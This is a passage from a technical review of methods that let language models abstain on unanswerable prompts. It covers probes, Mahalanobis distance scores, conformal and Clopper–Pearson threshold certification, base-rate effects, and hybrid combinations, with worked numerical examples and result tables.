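| Different reason for abstaining | Rises only if the prompt also looks unfamiliar | Depends on how much the two kinds overlap in the activations | Kamiński and colleagues' probes ranged from very good to worse than chance between mathematics and passages; Agnimo and colleagues tested distances on invented entities, but using responses |
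| Conversation instead of a single prompt | Rises whether or not the user has given enough information | May fail even if the reason for abstaining is the same | Kamiński and colleagues' single-prompt probes mostly failed on conversations |
| Harder question in a familiar style | Changes little | Changes little, because the question still has an answer | Wagner's probes scored correctly and wrongly answered questions alike; Agnimo and colleagues got about 0.50 for distances on short answers, using responses |

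## What does it take to turn a score into a decision to abstain?

A distance score's threshold can come from the reference set alone, while a probe's threshold usually comes from labelled validation data. Either way, the measured error rate holds only for prompts like those used to set the threshold.

### Setting the threshold for a distance score

The usual threshold is a percentile of the reference distances, such as the value that 5% of them exceed. These distances should come from prompts that were not used to fit the score. Suppose a developer fits a Mahalanobis distance to activations from 10,000 prompts, each with 4,096 Gaussian coordinates. The squared distances of the fitting prompts average exactly 4,096, but those of new prompts from the same source average about 6,940, because the estimated covariance matches the fitting prompts too closely. A threshold at the 95th percentile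 of the fitting prompts' squared distances, about 4,210, would reject practically every new prompt.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a method that works for any distance score and doesn't assume Gaussian activations. The developer sets aside n familiar prompts and computes, for each new prompt,

p = (1 + number of held-out prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

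The system abstains if p is at most 0.05. With 999 held-out prompts, this happens when the new prompt's distance exceeds the 50th largest held-out distance. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the held-out prompts, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

That 5% is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. Nearly half of those samples give a true false-alarm rate above 5%. One in ten gives a rate above 5.9% with 999 held-out prompts, or above about 7% with 199. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a higher threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a stated confidence. For 90% confidence with 999 prompts, the threshold becomes the 41st largest distance instead of the 50th.

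### Setting the threshold for a probe

A developer who has labelled validation prompts can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at every threshold, then use them to choose a threshold. With 100 unanswerable validation prompts, a measured detection rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Kamiński and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to validation data to convert the probe's score into a probability p that the prompt is unanswerable. Their system abstains if p is at least 0.5, which is the right threshold if answering an unanswerable prompt and declining an answerable one are equally bad. If the first error has loss c₁ and the second has loss c₂, abstaining has the lower expected loss when p·c₁ > (1 − p)·c₂, or p > c₂/(c₁ + c₂). When the first error is four times as bad as the second, the threshold falls to 0.2.

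### When few prompts are unanswerable

Researchers usually test probes on data in which half the prompts are unanswerable, but the share may be much lower in an application. Suppose 5% of 10,000 prompts are unanswerable, and a probe detects 85% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the answerable prompts.

- Of the 500 unanswerable prompts, the system declines 425.
- Of the 9,500 answerable prompts, it declines 950.
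- Only 425 of the 1,375 abstentions, or 31%, are right.

On balanced data, 89% of the same probe's abstentions would be correct. At a 5% base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.5%, with no loss of detection, for half of its abstentions to be correct.

A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate. A prompt with a 50% probability of being unanswerable on balanced data has only a 5% probability when 5% of prompts are unanswerable. To reach 50% in that application, it would need a probability of 95% on balanced data. A developer who knows the share of unanswerable prompts in the application can make this correction without new labels.

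The share of unanswerable prompts can sometimes be estimated from how often the probe fires. If the rate in the example rose from 13.75% to 25% of prompts, the share would be (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 20%, assuming the detection and false-alarm rates hadn't changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a related test on language models that choose between listed options. Comparing the mix of predicted options with its usual mix detected 95% to 99% of the simulated streams in which the frequencies of the correct options had changed. Detectors based on nearest-neighbour distance or confidence detected at most 1%, because each input still looked familiar.

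Thresholds for detecting hallucinated responses can also fail when the base rate changes. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of responses in a scientific domain contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% in a common-sense domain. Thresholds tuned on domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.06 in the common-sense domain, where flagging every response would score about 0.05.

The method of Bates and colleagues limits the expected share of false alarms among the prompts flagged in a batch. It counts a flag as a false alarm only when the prompt is familiar. Flagging an unfamiliar prompt counts as a correct detection even if the model answers it well, so a developer can't tell from the limit how many abstentions are right.

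### Why the guarantees lapse

The homework service's threshold rejected 5% of English problems but 99% of Afrikaans ones. The percentile gave the correct rejection rate for English problems, but it couldn't be used to predict the rate for any others.

The change can be much smaller. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on the Pile, a large text collection. The share of scores above the threshold stayed at 10% on held-out Pile text, but fell to 3.8% on answers with many numbers and rose to 12.7% on instructions from chats. That probe was for memorised text, but the abstention rate can also change across types of text when its threshold is set at a percentile.

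Saeed and colleagues measured how often thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered inputs below 10% fail on changed datasets. They set the thresholds using labelled calibration data from the original tasks and two additional datasets, then tested nine changed datasets with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. With the model's highest option probability as the score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests for Qwen3 0.6B and 5 for Qwen3 4B. A score learned from several measures of uncertainty reduced these counts to 5 and 3, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes absent from the calibration data.

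### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Kamiński and colleagues tested a complete abstention rule, which they call a gate, on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each kind of question, they used a probe trained on the other kinds and fitted the Platt scaling on that probe's training datasets, so the gate used no labels from the questions it was tested on. When the gate was triggered, it replaced the model's answer with a fixed refusal.

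For the two models whose gates were analysed by dataset, Qwen3.5 9B and Granite 4.1 8B, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of mathematics problems and on no SQuAD questions. Yet the probe ranked prompts better than chance in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations.

For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for answerable mathematics problems, 0.9 for unanswerable ones, 0.1 for answerable questions with passages and 0.2 for unanswerable ones. The ranking within each dataset is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects every mathematics problem and none of the passage questions. A threshold of 0.85 would separate answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems, and 0.15 would do the same for passage questions, but no single threshold works for both.

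Changing the overall threshold didn't fix the real gates either. The table shows how often each system abstained on unanswerable prompts and on answerable ones. The score is the share of all 2,368 prompts on which the system abstained correctly or gave the right answer.

| Model | Threshold | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.1 | 89% | 73% | 0.58 |
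| Qwen | 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.9 | 78% | 48% | 0.60 |
| Granite | 0.1 | 84% | 73% | 0.55 |
| Granite | 0.5 | 73% | 59% | 0.53 |
| Granite | 0.9 | 38% | 24% | 0.44 |

Across all four models, the gate with a threshold of 0.5 scored 0.15 to 0.21 higher than the unaided model. It scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the same model with a one-line instruction to abstain when it couldn't answer.

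The gain over the unaided models depends on how many prompts are unanswerable. Half were in this test, so a system that declined everything would have scored 0.50, more than any unaided model. If only 5% were unanswerable and the rates in the table stayed the same, Qwen would score about 0.34 with the gate and at least 0.40 without it, and Granite would score about 0.35 with the gate and at least 0.47 without it. The scores without the gate are lower bounds because the results at a threshold of 0.9 show only that Qwen and Granite answer at least 42% and 50% of the answerable prompts correctly.

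### Resetting only the threshold

Lavi and colleagues kept the difference-in-means direction from the old dataset and chose a new threshold using just 800 labelled prompts from the new one. This raised F1 from 73% to 82%, averaged over both models and all transfers between datasets, only 2.6% below the result for directions fitted on the new dataset.

The type of error depended on which dataset the direction came from. In Llama 3 8B, the direction from SQuAD rejected 84% of MuSiQue's answerable questions, while the direction from MuSiQue caught only 18.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable ones. MuSiQue prompts apparently score higher whether or not they have an answer. Resetting the threshold raised the detection rate on SQuAD to 78%.

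In one transfer, which used the Natural Questions direction in Llama, the reset raised the share of answerable MuSiQue questions accepted only from 28% to 29%. The same reset raised it from 52% to 74% in Gemma. The Llama result is puzzling because a stricter rule for abstaining should have balanced the two errors better.

A reset can't repair a poor ranking. On CREPE, it raised the SQuAD direction's F1 only from 46% to 62%.

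### Is a probe better than an instruction?

An instruction to abstain needs no activations or labels, so it is the natural baseline for any gate. It can also greatly increase how often a model abstains. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of unanswerable medical questions when the prompt didn't warn that some had no answer. The older GPT-4o chose it for 3.7% without a warning and for between 44% and 52% with one.

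Probes have beaten instructions when the training and test questions were of the same kind. Both of Lavi and colleagues' probes had a higher F1 than an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when tested on the datasets they were trained on. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, 2026) transferred a difference-in-means direction between four question-answering datasets. Its accuracy was 0.83 on the original dataset and fell by less than 3 percentage points on average on the others, where it was still more accurate than asking the model whether its context was sufficient. When Luo trained the model to make the same judgement by changing its activations or weights, accuracy on new datasets fell by 16 and 22 points, to below that of asking.

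Kamiński and colleagues' gates had to work on a new kind of question, which may explain why they did worse than the instruction. But a probe may add little even on familiar questions if the instruction already works. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3 4B Thinking, using a method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. The probe checked the model's reasoning after each segment. If it predicted that the question was unanswerable, the system stopped the reasoning and told the model to abstain. On 1,000 held-out prompts, abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the probe and 0.794 with an instruction to stop when information was missing.

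A probe can also be used to choose which questions get an instruction. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false premises, it challenged most sound premises as well as most false ones. Wagner then used a probe to select 35% of the questions and gave the instruction only for those. The model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when the questions were selected at random. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE's test set have false premises. At that rate, half of the model's challenges would be to false premises if the probe selected the questions, compared with 30% if every question came with the instruction. Even a challenge to a false premise can contain a wrong correction.

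### Asking for missing information

In a conversation, the system can ask for the missing detail instead of refusing. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on their 423 conversations, using probes trained on other conversations. When the gate fired, the model asked a question, and a simulated user replied with one of the facts not yet revealed.

They compared the probe with a gate that used the true labels and another that fired at random but equally often. They also tested a prompt that had the model restate everything the user had said before giving its final answer. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

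| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Restating the facts | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| True-label gate | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

The probe's timing was much better than random. Between 74% and 88% of the questions it triggered came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for the random gate. Its success rate was also within 0.08 of the true-label gate's in every model. But the probe significantly improved on the unaided model only for Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen worse. Restating the facts did at least as well as the probe in all four models, and clearly better in Qwen and Granite.

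Better detection wouldn't have helped much, because even with perfect labels Qwen stayed below its unaided score. One reason is that the models often recovered from answering too early. In a conversation about muffins, the gate wrongly let Qwen answer before the user had mentioned a donation, and Qwen calculated revenue of $144. When the user then said that a quarter of the muffins were for donation, Qwen corrected the figure to $108.

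Deriving the threshold from the penalties for asking and for answering wrongly didn't solve the problem either. When Kamiński and colleagues tried it, three models' scores stayed within about 0.02 of their earlier values, and Gemma's fell from 0.584 to 0.407.

### Separate limits for two kinds of error

Wagner's policy sets one limit on answering unanswerable questions and another on giving wrong answers to answerable ones. The system shows an answer only if an answerability score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. The confidence score comes from the model's output, so the system must generate an answer before deciding whether to show it.

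Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and to give an answer for at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong. The test used SelfAware questions in three separate parts:

1. On the first part, train the scores and choose both thresholds.
2. On the second part, count how many unanswerable and wrongly answered questions pass the fixed thresholds, and calculate an upper bound on each true rate.
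3. If both bounds are within the limits, the policy is certified. Measure its coverage on the third part.

The bounds are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds. Suppose none of 41 unanswerable questions passes. If the true pass rate were 7%, the chance of seeing no passes would be 0.93⁴¹, or about 5%, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 7%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

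| Model | Unanswerable questions passed | Upper bound | Wrong answers passed | Upper bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 41 | 7% | 7 of 22 | 52% | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1 of 28 | 16% | 5 of 18 | 50% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 of 41 | 11% | 9 of 22 | 60% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 41 | 7% | 3 of 18 | 38% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 41 | 7% | 7 of 23 | 50% | Yes |

For Llama, the certified two-threshold policy kept 0.75 of the model's correct answers, while a certified threshold on confidence alone kept 0.31. A confidence threshold has to be very strict to exclude unanswerable questions, because the model answers many of them as confidently as questions it gets wrong. For Qwen2.5 14B, the two-threshold policy kept 0.47, and the confidence threshold failed certification.

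The Llama figures are based on 16 correct answers in the test data, of which the two policies kept 12 and 5. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits, Llama's policy passed certification in 68 and kept 59% of correct answers on average. The three smaller models' policies passed in only 18 to 32 splits. Certificates were rarely wrong, with at most one violation in 18 for any model.

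Some failures came from the small samples. For Qwen2.5 3B, one accepted question out of 28 was enough to push the bound over 15%. Others came from the models, since Gemma got most answerable questions wrong and filtering by its confidence didn't exclude enough of its errors. No model passed in the main test when Wagner lowered the wrong-answer limit to 30% or 20%.

Each of these limits applies to a rate within one class. Unlike a limit on the share of abstentions that are right, it therefore stays valid if unanswerable questions become more or less common, provided that the questions within each class stay the same. It doesn't stay valid if the kind of question changes.

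A weak probe can also be certified if it declines most questions. On CREPE, Wagner certified gates for four of the five models to answer at most 15% of questions with false premises, but those gates accepted only 9% to 25% of sound questions. These rates are about what one would expect from the probes' AUROCs. If the scores are Gaussian and the AUROC is 0.71, a threshold that accepts 7% of questions with false premises accepts about 24% of sound ones.

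### What a distance score would need for a certificate

A percentile threshold guarantees only the false-alarm rate on familiar prompts. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that no test can guarantee its detection rate without information about the unfamiliar inputs it will be used on. For abstention, that information has to include examples of unanswerable prompts.

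A developer can test an abstention threshold with few examples. To certify with 95% confidence that the system answers at most 15% of unanswerable prompts, the developer needs 19 such prompts, and the system must abstain on all of them. A 5% limit requires 59. The prompts must be a random sample of the unanswerable prompts that the system will face, and the developer must fix the threshold before looking at them. Limiting wrong answers as well would require a sample of the model's errors on answerable prompts.

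With a weak score, the certificate would reduce coverage too much. In the earlier example where one of 4,096 coordinates shifts by 3, a Mahalanobis threshold that lets the model answer 15% of unanswerable prompts would let it answer only about 17% of answerable ones.

Saeed and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to limit errors using only nearest-neighbour distances. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.54 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.50 for the larger one. No threshold passed certification at a 5% or 10% error limit, so the system abstained on everything.

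*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that this is the only valid outcome when a score carries no information and the model's error rate is above the limit. Even with a perfect score, a model that would be wrong on a share μ of all inputs must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to keep the error rate among its answers within a limit α. With an error rate of 40% and a limit of 10%, that is a third of all inputs.

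## Does combining the two work better than either alone?

Combining the two might work better than either alone, because a distance score can flag a change that nobody labelled and a probe can detect a detail that a distance score misses. Researchers have combined distances with labels, and with the probabilities a model assigns to its own output, and most of these combinations outperformed their components. But the tests involved bad responses and unfamiliar texts, and none appears to have measured how well a combined score separates answerable from unanswerable prompts.

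### Adding distance to perplexity

In 2022, Ren and colleagues combined relative Mahalanobis distance with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of its output. They converted each score to a percentile rank and added the two ranks, so a summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110. This method requires no quality labels. The table shows the Kendall correlation of each score with output quality, as rated by people for summaries and by BLEURT for translations. The distances come from the model's output for summaries and from its input for translations.

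| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, four sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Adding distance and perplexity together helped when the texts came from several sources, but hardly at all when they all came from the familiar source. That makes sense if distance mainly identifies the sources a model handles badly, while perplexity ranks the outputs within a source. Perplexity ranks outputs less well as texts become less familiar. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.068 for summaries of chat dialogues.

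Ren and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the scores, using quality measurements for 10% of the data. The regression reached 0.422 on summaries from all four sources and 0.352 on translations from all sources, so using labels gave almost no improvement over the sum of ranks. When they rejected summaries in order of that sum, they removed the Reddit stories and chats first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN articles until they had rejected about 30% of the texts.

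Perplexity is available only after the model has written something, so this combination can be used to decide whether to show an answer but not whether to start one. Adding the scores also lets a good value on one make up for a bad value on the other, which Wagner's two-threshold policy doesn't allow.

### Training a regression on distances

Vazhentsev and colleagues used labels more heavily. Their method learns how to weight the distances from different layers:

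1. Have the model respond to a set of training prompts, grade the responses, and split them into two parts.
2. In the first part, keep the tokens of good responses and compute their mean and covariance at every layer.
3. In the second part, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every response token at every layer, then average over the tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 distances per response.
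4. Reduce the distances to the ten combinations that vary most, because distances from different layers can be highly correlated.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts response quality from those ten numbers.

The split matters because, as the earlier calculation showed, the examples used to estimate a covariance matrix get distances that are much too small.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets of questions and texts to summarise. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 if using a score to reject responses is no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 if it always removes the worst remaining response. Distances computed from averaged activations usually scored near or below zero. Computing a distance for each token before averaging worked better on nearly every dataset, and restricting the reference set to good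 responses added another 0.2 to 0.3 on two of them. The trained regression often did at least as well as the plain distance from the best single layer, and a developer would need labels to identify that layer.

The main competing probe was SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on middle-layer activations. Across 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure, the regression on relative distances beat SAPLMA in 13 for Llama but only 7 for Gemma. When the regression also received the probability of the whole response, it won in 15 for Llama and 11 for Gemma. SAPLMA didn't receive that probability, so part of the regression's lead comes from the extra input rather than from the distances.

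The regression had a clearer advantage on new data. In the next table, "other data" means that Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the method on 400 examples from each of the other datasets. The regression includes the response probability. All figures are prediction rejection ratios for Llama.

| Test dataset | Probability alone | Probe, own data | Probe, other data | Regression, own data | Regression, other data | Hybrid, other data |
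|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (chat summaries) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The probe became almost useless on every dataset. The regression degraded less, perhaps because it has only about a dozen weights and so fewer ways to pick up cues specific to its training data. It still did worse than the response probability alone on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA.

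The hybrid in the last column ranks a response by its probability alone when the regression's distance-based score is low, and by a weighted average of its ranks on the two measures when that score is high. It never did noticeably worse than the probability alone, but it did no better on three of the five datasets. Much of its robustness therefore seems to come from the probability, which doesn't depend on training data for the detector.

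*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes for predicting response quality largely fail on new data, and that the trained Mahalanobis method looks robust when the new data is similar to the training data but doesn't always keep that advantage when the data differs more. On tasks with long answers, probes transferred substantially better when the responses used for training and testing were graded by a language model rather than by an automatic consistency score.

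All these methods score a response, and their labels record whether the response was good. A developer could instead compute the same distances from a prompt's tokens and fit the regression to labels for whether the prompt is answerable, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Learning how to pool, with any number of outliers

*AP-OOD* combines distances with labels in a different way. Its starting point is the problem described earlier, that a prompt with token activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0) has the same average as one with (0, 2) and (0, −2). It replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weight of each token activation z is proportional to

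exp(β w·z)

where w is a learned direction and β controls how unequal the weights are. The method pools all the reference tokens in the same way, and measures the squared gap between the prompt and the reference set along w. It then adds up the gaps for many such directions. With β = 0, every token has the same weight, and the result can reproduce ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose every reference prompt has the tokens (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with w = (1, 0) and β = 1. The weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so each reference prompt has a pooled value of 1.93 along w. The reference set as a whole has the same value, so the gap for a reference prompt is zero. For the prompt with tokens (0, 2) and (0, −2), both weights are 0.5 and the pooled value is 0. Its squared gap is 1.93², or about 3.7, so the method separates two prompts whose tokens have the same average.

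Without outliers, training chooses directions that keep the reference prompts' distances small, and a penalty stops w from shrinking to zero. If outliers are available, training also increases their distances. The distance formula is the same in both cases, so a developer can start without outliers and add them gradually.

The table shows AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar articles with the BBC summarisation model that Ren and colleagues had used. The outliers are samples of general web text.

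| Outliers | Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mahalanobis | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| None | AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.814 | 0.933 |
| 10,000 | Linear classifier | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | AP-OOD | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Better pooling accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test without outliers, raising β from 0 to 0.25 increased the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.67 to 0.98. But the version without outliers isn't entirely label-free, because the researchers used a validation set of outliers to choose β and the number of directions.

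Outliers helped more on translation, where unfamiliar sentences were harder to detect. The average AUROC there rose from 0.75 with no outliers to 0.88 with 100,000. On the Reddit stories and chats, as few as eight outliers were enough for almost perfect detection with either AP-OOD or a linear classifier.

Eight examples would not be enough for a small change such as a missing number. Return to the case with 4,096 coordinates, where unanswerable prompts differ by 3 standard deviations in one of them. Suppose the developer has so many answerable prompts that their mean is known exactly, and uses a difference in means as the probe. With n labelled unanswerable prompts, sampling error adds 4,096/n to the squared length of the estimated direction, and the transfer formula gives these AUROCs:

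| Labelled unanswerable prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

Mahalanobis distance reached 0.53 in the same example, so even eight labels improve on it slightly. For the large change, where all the other coordinates shift by 0.3, eight labels give an AUROC above 0.999. Subtler differences therefore justify collecting more labels, though most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred. Similarly, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 200 to 500 graded responses worked nearly as well as the full training set on four of the six datasets where they varied the number.

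The kind of outlier also matters. *AP-OOD* acknowledges that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary, which may be in the wrong place if later inputs differ from them. For example, a detector trained with web text as outliers can learn to recognize text that isn't a BBC article, but it won't learn to recognize that a quantity is missing.

### Distance from a probe's boundary

Some methods use the word "distance" for a different quantity, the distance from an activation to the boundary where a probe's probability is 50%. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use it to choose training examples for a method they call GeoDe. The method changes the model's own weights so that it learns to say "I don't know":

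1. Have the model answer 10,000 trivia questions, and train a logistic probe to predict from its activations which answers are correct.
2. For each of the remaining training questions, compute |w·h + b|/‖w‖, the distance from the activation h to the probe's boundary.
3. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary.
4. Train the model to give the correct answer to the questions on one side, and to reply "I don't know" to those on the other.

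Questions near the boundary may have unreliable labels, for example because the model guessed correctly. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 for the tenth of questions nearest the boundary. When An and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on different quarters of the data, a combined score for answering and abstaining well was 77.6 with the quarter farthest from the boundary, 74.6 with the middle one and 73.2 with the nearest.

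The trained Qwen model also abstained on 88% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 74% when it was only given an instruction, even though its labels came from correct and incorrect answers. This is limited evidence, because the test counts only unanswerable questions, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. On questions with false premises, training without the distance filter worked better, at 72% compared with 68% with the filter.

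A prompt can be far from the probe's boundary without resembling the probe's training data. In the earlier example with two coordinates, answerable prompts were centred on (0, 0) and unanswerable ones on (0, 1.5), with variances of 4 and 0.25. The probe's boundary was the line where the second coordinate is 0.75.

| Activation | Probability of being unanswerable | Distance from the boundary | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class |
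|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1% | 0.75 | 0 |
| (0, 0.75) | 50% | 0 | 2.25 |
| (20, 0) | 1% | 0.75 | 100 |
| (0, 6) | Over 99.9% | 5.25 | 81 |

The probe has low confidence on the ordinary prompt at (0, 0.75) but high confidence on the prompts at (20, 0) and (0, 6), which are unlike anything in the training data. Distance from the probe's boundary therefore can't show whether a prompt is outside the region where the probe was trained.

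It can still help with ambiguous prompts of a familiar kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that uses a probe's decision when its score is extreme and sends the cases in between to a larger language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model for every case, though the margins of error were wide.

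### Trusting a probe only near its training data

The table suggests another combination, in which the distance score decides whether to trust the probe and the probe decides whether to abstain. It could work as follows:

1. Store the mean activation of each class in the probe's training data, along with a shared covariance matrix.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the nearer mean.
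3. Set a threshold that 95% of held-out prompts from the same source fall below.
4. If a new prompt is below the threshold, use the probe. Otherwise, use a fallback, such as an instruction to abstain when information is missing.

This is a proposal. No published test appears to have applied it to an answerability probe.

The arrangement would turn one weakness of distance scores into an advantage. In the homework example, 94% of the problems with a missing number stayed below the distance threshold, so they would reach the probe, which can detect them. But about 99% of Afrikaans problems would go to the fallback, including those on which the probe would have worked.

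The distance check would fail if a new kind of unanswerability changed the activations only slightly. If it added 3 to a coordinate that the probe ignores, about 94% of such prompts would pass the check, and the probe would score them like answerable ones. The check also could not detect that different activations now belonged to unanswerable prompts, as in the earlier example with four clusters.

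The closest existing method is by Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, who reduce trust in a trained network gradually as Mahalanobis distance grows. Applied to the probability p that a probe gives, a simple version of their rule would be

p′ = T·p + (1 − T)·p₀

where T is a trust weight between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the distance increases, and p₀ is a fallback probability. Ziomek and colleagues report that the networks' predictions got worse at larger distances on the tasks they examined, which is the relationship the check relies on. Their experiments covered tables, images and text, but they adjusted the predictions of whole networks instead of probes on a language model.

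The fallback value, p₀, would matter a great deal. Suppose 5% of prompts are unanswerable, the developer sets p₀ to 0.05, and the probe gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being unanswerable. With T = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.475. With T close to zero, it is about 0.05, so the system would answer almost every very unfamiliar prompt, even with an abstention threshold as low as 0.2. A developer who wants caution would have to choose a higher p₀ or send those prompts elsewhere.

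Ziomek and colleagues fit the trust weight using only familiar validation data, where some examples lie farther out than others. This could be difficult for an answerability probe, because if the probe makes almost no mistakes on familiar prompts at any distance, the validation data contains little information about how quickly trust should fall for prompts farther out than those.

### What to use with the labels available

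Without labels, an instruction to abstain is the best starting point, because it beat Kamiński and colleagues' gates on kinds of question missing from the probes' training data. A distance score can then select unfamiliar prompts for an extra check, but this use is an inference from how the scores behave, and nobody has measured its benefit for unanswerable prompts. Experiments on other tasks support two more specific choices. Distances work better when computed without averaging the tokens first. Adding the ranks of distance and perplexity helps when inputs come from several sources and the system can write an answer before deciding whether to abstain.

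If the developer has labels for only one kind of prompt, a probe is the better choice for that kind. Experiments on held-out prompts, including minimal pairs, directly support this, and a few hundred labels may be enough. For everything else, the developer should keep the instruction, because a probe's results on other kinds of prompt range from very good to worse than chance. Adding the distance check is reasonable, but its value is unproven and it would miss subtle new kinds.

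A developer with labels for several kinds of example can train one probe on all of them. To estimate how the probe will do on a new kind, the developer can retrain it with each kind left out in turn, as Kamiński and colleagues did. For a fair estimate, the developer should choose the layer without using the omitted kind. If the pooled probe does badly on a kind it was trained on, the covariance-weighted cosine between probes trained separately on each kind can show whether they conflict. This measure predicted transfer well for Ying and colleagues.

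Separate probes would avoid such a conflict. The system would abstain if any probe fired, which would cause more false alarms. Three probes that each reject 5% of answerable prompts could together reject up to 15%.

With several labelled kinds of prompt, the developer could also fit the distance check properly. Leaving out one kind at a time lets the developer measure how often the probe is wrong at different distances from its training data, which isn't possible with validation prompts of familiar kinds. That this would work is also an inference, and with only three or four kinds, the fitted relationship could easily fail on the next one.
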